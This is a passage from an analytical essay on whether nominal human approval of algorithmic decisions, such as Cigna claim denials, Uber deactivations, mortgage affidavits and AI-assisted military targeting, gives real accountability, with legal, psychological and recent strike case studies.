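Several of these signs appeared together at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on a Cigna process called PxDx. Software checked whether Cigna accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a Cigna doctor signed the denial.

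According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit", one doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

The company's own counts support this without anyone having to time the doctors. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. That period had about 40 working days, or 320 hours, so she had less than 10 seconds for each claim even if she did nothing else.

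Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that:

- the software only matched codes and was not artificial intelligence
- the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and took place after treatment
- Cigna automatically paid the vast majority of the claims involved, and the denials were less than 1 per cent of all its claims
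- most patients had nothing extra to pay after a denial

The statement omits how long doctors spent and whether they opened files. Part of it is a reasonable defence of the software, since comparing codes with a published policy may need little medical judgment. But if so, the doctor's signature added nothing, and Cigna still sent patients letters in which a doctor declared their tests not "medically necessary".

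One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received such a letter about a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previous record of the deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer overturned the denial, and Cigna paid.

Few patients appeal when an insurer denies a claim. Cigna expected 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx denial. PBS News Hour's *How algorithms are used to deny health insurance claims* (2023) reports that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed against fewer than 0.2 per cent. A small number of reversals therefore doesn't prove that an insurer's doctors were right. After an air strike, the target cannot appeal at all, and his relatives may not know that software had flagged him.

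A later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes pressure on reviewers at Cigna. In early 2022, the company's dashboards allowed four minutes to decide whether to authorise a treatment in advance. A doctor named Day, whom Cigna threatened with dismissal, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the work properly in that time.

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. The complaint uses the same average of 1.2 seconds as ProPublica, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

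Investigators could make the same calculation for each officer on a targeting desk if they had the approval counts and duty rosters. Reporters were able to do this at Cigna because they saw the doctors' monthly scorecards, but armies can classify the equivalent records.

### When a score is already the decision

Courts have had to decide whether a person's involvement in a decision was real enough to count. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation can try to avoid the rule by having an employee make the final decision.

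The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA explained its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

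The Court held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have the information needed to explain the score.

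The judges considered how far the outcome depended on the score, not how long the bank's employee had spent on the file or what the employee was thinking. Hamburg's data protection commissioner quickly applied the reasoning to AI. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the commissioner observed that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for other people's decisions.

The gap that worried the Court could also appear after a killing. The duty officer in the station case can't explain the 91 per cent match, and the company that built the software can say it never decides whom to shoot. If officers approve nearly every match above 90 per cent, the Court's reasoning suggests that the match should be treated as the decision, and that whoever produced it should have to explain it.

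The judgment hardly applies here as law, because the GDPR doesn't cover national security, and police work falls under a separate EU directive with its own restriction on fully automated decisions. Neither governs how Israel or the United States selects targets. An investigator would also need to know how often approvers followed the score, and armies rarely publish that figure.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

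*Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary (Metikoš, 2023), describes guidance from European data protection regulators that requires human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidance, a decision is also not solely automated if the person takes other factors into account, and the only other factor B. considered was whether a voice was male.

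Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested this standard in the Netherlands. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told a court in Amsterdam that software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialised team then investigated. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the court accepted this explanation as proof of "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

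In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to a summary by Eurofound (2023), an EU research agency. The review team worked in Kraków, and Uber had not supplied examples or numbers to show what the team did, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case. The first court had accepted a description of much the same procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that people had followed it.

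The IDF describes a three-stage approval process, but three people can rubber-stamp a target as easily as one. An inquiry could fairly ask how many targets each of them had refused, and ask for examples.

In its rulings on Uber and Ola, the appeal court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about automated decisions, including their fraud-probability scores. The companies had to disclose the main factors and their weights in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a person makes the final choice. The limit also gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because they have to explain less if a court accepts the review as genuine.

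A case is simpler if nobody reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. The authority concluded that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated accounts without meaningful human involvement. The French regulator CNIL, which helped with the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions*. Uber has appealed. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations.

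Unlike a bombed family, the drivers knew that Uber had acted against them, had a legal right of access to their data, and had a union's support. If a military refuses to hand over its examples and numbers, investigators may be unable to tell whether it is hiding proper reviews or a lack of them.

### Reasons supplied too late

The closest parallel to a targeting approval may be a judge's permission to tap a phone. In both cases, an official must first approve a request to act against a named person who knows nothing about it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dragojević v. Croatia* (2015) concerned a sailor, Ante Dragojević, whom prosecutors suspected of smuggling drugs from Latin America. In 2007 a judge in Zagreb issued four surveillance orders involving him, each on the day prosecutors asked for it.

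Croatian law required the judge to give written reasons specific to the case. The first order referred to the prosecutors' request and a police report, and stated that "the investigation cannot be carried out by other means". The later orders used nearly the same phrase. One mentioned that the suspects were in constant contact, a detail taken from the prosecutors' request. The European Court found that the orders gave no details showing why the judge suspected Dragojević or why less intrusive methods would not work.

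Croatia's courts had held that a trial court could later make up for reasons missing from a surveillance order. The court that convicted Dragojević called the orders "sufficient and well-reasoned" and noted that they had led to an indictment. The European Court disagreed because the judge's scrutiny was meant to prevent unjustified surveillance before it began, and reasons another court added afterwards could not do that. The European Court held that the practice "opens the door to arbitrariness" and found a violation of the right to private life.

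It did not have to find out what the judge had been thinking. The judge may have studied the police report for an hour, but the law required reasons in the order, and it contained none. Whether an order contains reasons is much easier to establish than whether an approver honestly believed something. But an official or a program can pass such a test by filling an order with details that nobody has assessed.

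The consequences for the criminal case were limited because the Court found no violation of Dragojević's right to a fair trial, even though the evidence against him included the recordings. The Court's view of reasons supplied afterwards is open to dispute. In *Matanović*, another Croatian case, Judge Lemmens agreed that missing reasons made the surveillance unlawful but rejected the majority's criticism of the courts that had later supplied them.

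An investigator can't simply apply the ruling to air strikes, because it depended on a national law that required written reasons in advance. The laws of war contain no general requirement of that kind, and an approver facing an urgent threat may have no time to write reasons down. Dragojević was also able to read the orders and challenge them in court, which a person killed in a strike cannot do.

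After a killing, it is still useful to distinguish the reasons the approver had at the time from reasons found later. Suppose an army bombs a man because of his score and then finds intelligence that he commanded a rocket unit. The intelligence is relevant to whether he was a lawful target, but it is not evidence that the approver had grounds for thinking so, because she had never seen it. If the army objects when critics judge its decisions in hindsight, it cannot use later intelligence as the approver's reasons.

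## What can investigators learn from the person who approved?

Refusal counts and records of opened files can show that an approver probably did not assess her targets, but investigators have to ask her who told her to work that way and what she thought she was doing.

### A witness to the procedure

Even a nominal approver can be a valuable witness, and that is perhaps the best reason for having one. Someone who clicks "approve" sixty times a day knows what the screen shows, how long colleagues take, how the shift commander treats people who fall behind, and which instructions were given orally. Armies don't write all of this down, and the written directive may require the opposite of what staff were told. If ten people from the same desk separately remember a spoken order to stop opening the evidence, their testimony is strong proof of that order, even if none of them remembers a single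 target.

Approvers can also speak before any inquiry begins. The public knows how officers approved Lavender's targets mainly because six of them talked to Abraham. If a weapon had selected and attacked the same people without an approver, there would have been no officer like B. to describe approving them.

However, people other than approvers can also be witnesses. One of Abraham's sources had worked with the team that trained Lavender, and a fully automatic system would still have engineers and commanders who might talk. An approver adds first-hand knowledge of the last step before the attack. This helps the public understand how an army chooses its targets, but it may be much less useful to a family that wants to know about one death.

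### The foreclosure signers

Something similar happened in the American mortgage business. In about half the states, a lender must go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. To win without a trial, the lender files an affidavit in which an employee swears to know from the company's records what the borrower owes. Other staff and their software prepare the case, and the court relies on that one named employee to confirm it.

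Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, a large loan company. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer working unpaid for a Maine homeowner named Nicolle Bradbury, questioned him under oath. Stephan said he signed 8,000 to 10,000 documents a month, which leaves a full-time employee little more than a minute for each. He checked the figures, the borrower's name, and his authority to sign for that lender. He did not know what else an affidavit contained. He did not look at the attached documents or sign in front of a notary. Erica Johnson-Seck, who signed for the lender OneWest, had testified a year earlier that she spent no more than 30 seconds on a document.

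Because of their testimony, GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September, other big lenders suspended foreclosures, and the judge in Maine cancelled the judgment against Bradbury. In 2012 five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The signers had described the practice themselves, so nobody had to infer it from statistics.

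But Stephan could not tell the court whether Bradbury owed the money, because he had not studied the loan contract or her payment history. She had in fact fallen behind after losing her job, and the lenders said that most of the other borrowers had also missed payments. They may have been right, but even an honest signer could not have confirmed or denied it for any particular house.

Someone therefore had to review the foreclosure files, and in 2011 federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to hire consultants to do it case by case. The work was so slow and expensive that in January 2013 the regulators ended it for most of the companies. They instead arranged payments to about four million borrowers, setting the amounts by broad category without determining whether each borrower had been harmed.

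An inquiry into machine-recommended killings could likewise hear candid testimony about the practice and then be unable to finish reviewing the individual cases. It would also have less evidence than a mortgage review, which can draw on a contract, bank statements, and a living borrower who can dispute the sum.

### Can people report their own reasons?

Stephan admitted he had not read the documents. An approver who says she assessed the target, and explains how, may be harder to evaluate, because she could be sincere and still be wrong about her own reasons.

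The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from left to right, from 12 per cent to 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all of them denied that it had affected them when the interviewer suggested it.

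Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation, and found that the two were often much alike. They concluded that people who explain a judgment often work out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, as a stranger would, rather than observing its cause.

Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that a position effect is visible only to someone who compares many shoppers. A shopper who doesn't know about it may still know why she chose her pair. She may have examined the stockings from left to right and liked the last pair best. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report thoughts they were paying attention to, especially if they report them at the time or immediately afterwards. On this view,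 an approver who consciously compared two faces could say so that afternoon, but one who didn't would have no such thought to report, whenever she was asked.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published a Swedish experiment on what people say when they have no accurate reason to report. A researcher showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researcher then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three rounds, the researcher used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

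Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once, and no more than 26 per cent even when counting every case in which someone said afterwards that they had suspected something. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

People who missed a swap usually explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues rated the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no clear difference between those for real choices and those for swapped ones. An investigator who trusts an account because it is detailed and confident could therefore be making a mistake.

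The same research group later got similar results with other choices. In a 2010 experiment, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then explained their preference while sampling the one they had rejected. They detected no more than a third of the swaps. In a 2012 experiment, the researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey about moral questions, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own. In 2016, Elizabeth Loftus, an American expert on witness memory, and her colleagues applied the idea to eyewitnesses by altering people's earlier reports of a crime shown on slides. Many of the witnesses failed to notice, and some later remembered the altered version.

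These findings have limits too. Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and some participants may have noticed a swap but been too polite to mention it. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces. For some choices, an interviewer carefully guided participants through a description of how they had decided, and they then detected about 80 per cent of the swaps. This suggests that skilled questioning could help investigators, although Petitmengin's participants were describing a choice they had just made.

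### Asking about one approval among thousands

An officer who approves 60 targets a day, six days a week, makes about 4,700 approvals in three months. Suppose an inquiry then asks her about one of them. Even if the strike has since become famous and she has thought about it often, when she approved it, nothing set the target apart from the other 59 that day, so she had no particular reason to remember doing so.

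The person who approved the target will probably remember her routine much better than the individual case. She may say "I would have checked the photograph", which describes her habit but doesn't establish whether she checked it in this case. If investigators show her the file before questioning her, she may construct a reason from its contents, and neither she nor they could easily distinguish that reason from a memory.

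The experiments suggest several ways to question her:

- Before showing her the file, investigators could ask her to pick out the targets she approved from a set that includes some she never saw. If she can't, her reasons for approving one of them deserve little weight.
- They could ask an officer from another shift, who knows the rules but not the case, to guess why she approved it. If his guess matches her explanation, her explanation may be a guess as well.
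- They could ask what would have made her refuse. An approver who assessed targets should be able to describe some that she turned down and what was wrong with them.
- They could avoid asking "why did you approve him?" at the start, because the question assumes that she had a reason.

A log of the files an approver opened may support her account, so investigators need not disbelieve every approver. Without such a record, a reason she gives months later, even a good one, is weak evidence that she had it at the time.

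The most reliable thing a nominal approver can tell an inquiry may be that she had no reason of her own for approving a target. An officer who admits that she looked at nothing is easier to believe because she is speaking against her own interest, as B. was when he called himself "a stamp of approval". She would also be describing something she did thousands of times.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

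That admission could put her at risk, since an approver whose click led to an unlawful killing may also be a suspect. The best-known definitions of war crimes are in the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. Israel and the United States have not joined the ICC, and their courts would apply their own law.

*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) applies the statute to a drone operator whose role is much like an approver's. The drone classifies a vehicle as an enemy vehicle and sends the operator a request for permission to fire. The operator agrees, and the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car.

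The ICC's default rule requires intent and knowledge. To convict the operator of attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to prove that he knew the people in the car were civilians and meant to attack them. If he trusted the machine, he did not know they were civilians. The law treats this as a mistake of fact, and Coco explains that at the ICC such a mistake has to be honest but not reasonable, although judges may doubt the honesty of a very unreasonable one. Automation bias can therefore clear an operator, because it explains why he sincerely believed something false.

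It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Under a footnote in the ICC's rules, the accused must personally have made that value judgment. An operator who accepted the machine's output without thinking about the target's neighbours probably made no such judgment, so prosecutors could not prove this element either.

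Other courts and legal systems have used lower standards, and scholars have proposed more. The table applies the standards that Coco discusses to an approver who believed a wrong recommendation:

| Mental element | What prosecutors must prove | Likely result for the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge (ICC) | She knew he was a civilian and meant to attack him | Not guilty |
| Wilful blindness (a proposed reading of the ICC rule) | She thought he was very probably a civilian and avoided finding out | Usually not guilty, and the ICC had not adopted this reading by 2023 |
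| Recklessness (used by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia) | She saw that the machine might be wrong and accepted the risk | Guilty only if she foresaw the error |
| Negligence (possible in national law) | She took a risk that a reasonable person in her position would not have taken | Possibly guilty |
| Strict liability (a possible reform) | She approved the attack | Guilty |

An approver's criminal liability can depend heavily on what he knew about the error rate. The officers said they had heard that about one in ten of Lavender's targets was wrong. An officer who knew this could hardly claim that an error was unforeseeable, so a court that accepted recklessness as enough for guilt might convict him. Under the ICC's rule, he could still answer that he thought each man was nine times as likely to be a militant as not.

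The answer is less convincing for a whole day's work. If each of 60 targets had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 99.8 per cent. On almost every shift, the officer would approve an attack on at least one person who did not belong on the list, without knowing who. But prosecutors normally have to prove a crime in relation to a particular attack, and the chance that any particular target was wrong would still be 10 per cent.

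### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

Someone who approves a policy for the entire list can't rely on the odds for a single target in the same way, because he knows in advance that the list will include many mistakes. Coco notes that the ICC has sometimes treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence that the attacker meant to hit civilians, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area. It is uncertain whether judges would apply this reasoning to a list in which a tenth of the people were included by mistake.

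Prosecutors could also use command responsibility, the rule that makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their forces. The standard is lower because it is enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes. But someone under the commander must have committed a crime. An approver may have lacked criminal intent because she trusted the machine. In that case, Coco doubts that she committed a crime for which her commander could answer, so he could also escape liability.

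In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to close this gap by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander must train subordinates, step in when they are about to break the law, and discipline them afterwards. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with the laws of war, and intervening would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the software, since punishing a program makes no sense. The commander would be liable if he should have known that the system was producing unlawful attacks. He could not simply accept its recommendations, because commanders must seek out reasonably available information.

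This standard would put useful pressure on whoever told officers to adopt Lavender's lists. A commander who saw a 10 per cent error rate and then dropped the remaining checks would find it hard to claim that he could not have known. Scharf and Bazzy concede that the standard is difficult to apply to opaque systems, which may give a commander little warning of a particular error.

The larger difficulty is legal, because on the orthodox view Coco describes, a subordinate must be human. A minority of scholars would count a prohibited act as a crime even without a guilty mind, but no court had adopted that approach by 2023. Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that software has no intent, so it is hard to see what crime the digital subordinate has committed.

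They also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. This doesn't depend on calling the software a subordinate, but prosecutors would have to show that the system made unlawful attacks more likely than some alternative. Nobody has published the error rate of the manual procedure that Lavender partly replaced.

Scharf and Bazzy would extend the idea of a commander to operators, developers and procurement officers, each of whom influences how the system works. That makes sense for a developer who chose biased training data. It is less fair to an approver like B., who could not change the threshold and had orders to look no further, because it would increase his legal responsibility without giving him more power.

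### Is an innocent mistake by a machine any worse?

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics make too much of such gaps. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that soldiers have always made mistakes for which nobody is criminally liable. If a soldier attacks a car that he sincerely mistakes for a tank, or a normally reliable missile malfunctions, the deaths are "non-criminal accidents". He thinks autonomous weapons raise a special concern only if they create a larger accountability gap than human soldiers do. He expects them eventually to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would make the gap smaller.

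The international lawyer Marta Bo replied to him in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). She accepts that the gap already exists but rejects the idea that the law must tolerate it. She thinks human and machine errors are now too closely linked to count separately. A developer's assumption can produce a bad recommendation, which a hurried officer then approves. Each person can blame a flaw somewhere else, and calling the result a "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole system. Bo wants criminal law to give more attention to failures of supervision and to foreseeable risks. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system, so both were predicting what judges would do.

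Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered that automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, the danger is that a person overrules it. He would therefore keep humans in the loop only if the weapons are untrustworthy. He did not return to accountability for mistakes.

Heller's comparison works well for counting crimes and deaths, but it leaves out whether anyone can explain the deaths. Suppose soldiers who choose targets by eye wrongly kill 100 civilians during a campaign, and can explain 80 of those deaths by something they saw. Software with nominal human approvers wrongly kills 50, and the approvers can explain five. All 150 deaths might be non-criminal accidents. The software has halved the number of deaths, but the number that no soldier or approver can explain has risen from 20 to 45.

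If an army had to choose, saving 50 lives would matter more than explaining 25 additional deaths, and Heller would be right to prefer the software. But an army may not have to choose, since it could use accurate software and still require its officers to examine the evidence. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 book chapter, supports Bo on this point by tracing any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology itself.

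### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Prosecution might fail to reach anyone, or it might reach the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes one way this happens, in which people assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what an automated system did. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies accidents involving automated systems, named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

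Bo cites research on aviation that found this pattern. As automated systems took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed with the pilot.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Federal accident investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its drivers badly, and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a car that normally drove itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

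Vasquez bore some blame if she was looking at her phone, but punishing her did not explain why the car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle. The accident investigators found the explanation by examining the software.

An approver on a targeting desk is even easier to blame, because her name is on the decision. In the station case, the police could suspend the duty officer and announce that they had dealt with the matter, while leaving the threshold of 90 in force. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a policy brief, warns that an organisation can hold the wrong person in the chain accountable. It adds that responsibility for a joint decision by a person and a machine can be harder to divide than responsibility for deploying a fully autonomous weapon. If so, adding an approver could make it less clear who should answer for a death.

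A good reply to Elish is that a person who knows she will have to answer for a death has a motive to check the target. Blame that seems harsh after a killing might have prevented it if the officer had expected to be blamed. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* starts from the principle that people should be able to demand that other people answer for killings. It defends a way of assigning accountability to a human even when the usual methods of holding an individual responsible fail.

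The evidence that accountability makes people more careful with automation is mixed. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a 1998 study of professional pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Their sense of responsibility may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Coco still finds the idea appealing, partly because people who feel that the machine is responsible put in less effort.

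A motive to check also helps only if the officer is able to check. Threatening B. with prison would not have given him another photograph or permission to spend an hour on each man. He could have refused the work or insisted on a written order stating that 20 seconds was enough. The order would have helped an inquiry by naming someone who had the power to change the procedure. Fear of blame could therefore shift responsibility back to the planners, provided that officers can demand such orders without losing their jobs.

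### When the witness needs a lawyer

A witness who might be prosecuted also has good reason to say nothing. Many legal systems let people refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them, and a competent lawyer would tell the duty officer to use that right. Investigators would then lose her account of the threshold, the instructions and the queue, which is the most useful evidence she has.

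Stephan described his routine in a civil lawsuit, before anyone was talking about a scandal. B. spoke to a journalist who kept his name secret, so no inquiry can ask him a follow-up question. Laws that made negligent approval a crime would give officers a stronger motive to check targets, but they would also make an account like B.'s close to a confession. Treating operators as commanders, as Scharf and Bazzy suggest, would have much the same effect.

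A state can try to get the testimony by promising not to use it to prosecute the witness. Britain's Attorney General made this promise to witnesses at the inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when soldiers fatally shot civilians at a march in Northern Ireland in January 1972. The inquiry still concluded in its 2010 report that many of the soldiers had knowingly given false accounts to justify their shooting. The promise did not remove other reasons to lie, such as loyalty and shame, and the soldiers gave their oral evidence more than 30 years after the shooting.

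Such a promise can also ruin a later trial. In 1987 the US Congress gave this kind of immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide involved in secret arms sales to Iran, and he testified on television. A jury later convicted him of three crimes. In 1990 an appeals court set the convictions aside because his protected testimony might have influenced the witnesses against him.

The state may give up less by offering immunity to a nominal approver. If she honestly trusted the software, a war-crimes prosecution would probably fail under the ICC's standard anyway, while her testimony about her orders could help to convict someone more senior. But investigators would need to know that she was a nominal approver before they offered immunity, because an officer who recognised a civilian on the screen and still approved the strike would be just as willing to claim, to get immunity, that she had never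 looked.

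## What have inquiries into recent strikes been able to establish?

Investigators can offer an approver immunity only after someone has opened an inquiry and identified the approver. The public doesn't know who approved several recent American strikes that killed civilians, and most of what it knows about why they happened came from reporters and anonymous officials.

| Strike | Who approved it | Role of software | Reason made public | Main channel |
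|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup truck near El Buur, Somalia, April 2018 | A special operations task force, nobody named | Unknown | Staff watching the truck took a woman and child for a man | Freedom of information request |
| Parked car at al-Qaim, Iraq, February 2024 | Unknown | Unclear, after conflicting official answers | None | Reporters' questions |
| Boat in the Caribbean, September 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Frank Bradley | None known | The administration said the boat carried drug traffickers | Official statements and closed briefings |
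| School in Minab, Iran, February 2026 | Senior commanders, nobody named | Staff used Maven, but nobody has established an error by it | An outdated database entry described the school as a military site | Anonymous officials |

### "No way of knowing" at al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three American troops in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing next to it. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the night's targets.

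Two years later, reporters asked whether AI had caused the error that killed al-Rawi. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), published as a joint investigation, first reported the military's answer on 10 March 2026. A Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", then added, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

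The spokesperson's answer concerned one strike, and whether it was among those that one official had in mind. Published accounts of the answer are broader. Airwars opens its own article by saying that the military has no way of knowing whether it used AI in "specific airstrikes". Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, attributes to the Department of War the view that nobody can determine whether AI was involved in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq.

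Even the narrow version is a poor result for an inquiry. The two statements can both be true, because investigators will find no indication of AI if nobody recorded its use, but then the first statement is no reassurance. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that the assessments have not so far examined the technology used to choose targets.

Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answer implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right, but it is also possible that the records are classified, that the spokesperson had no access to them, or that Moore spoke imprecisely about a night when Maven helped with only some of the targets.

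Central Command also told The Independent that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. By this account people did assess the target, so there is no evidence here of a rubber stamp. However, the military has not published what the analysts thought the car was. It described the night's targets as command centres, rocket launchers and supply facilities, and a car parked in a quiet street doesn't obviously fit any of these. An Air Force general sent Al-Rawi's family a two-line letter of condolence with no explanation.

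Some older American files still contain the reasons for strikes. Declassified documents that Airwars examined show that US forces attacked a vehicle on 11 May 2017 because of its speed. Officials who reviewed the footage afterwards quickly saw that the dead were children. Speed is a terrible reason for thinking that a car contains fighters, and anyone can now see that because someone recorded it. The public waited more than three years for the document.

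### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported in March that at least 165 civilians were killed. Iranian state media later reported 182 dead, including 168 children. Bloomberg's more recent figure, published in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, is more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

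The immediate reason for the attack emerged within two weeks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images showed that a fence separated the two by 2016 and that the school had since acquired a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

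When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery, so investigators had to find out why that check had failed. Twenty-five senators gave part of the answer in a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in July. Citing press reports, they wrote that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. At Stockwell, too, the people with doubts had no reliable way to tell the person who decided.

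According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an image of that age would date from about 2019, when the dividing wall was already complete and the play area painted, so it should have shown the school. Perhaps the image was older than reported and staff failed to get a newer one, or perhaps it did show the school and they did not recognise it. Anyone with access to the target file could probably tell which.

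### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, said databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to them, senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Another CNN source, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said of the data that "it was obviously old info". The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this.

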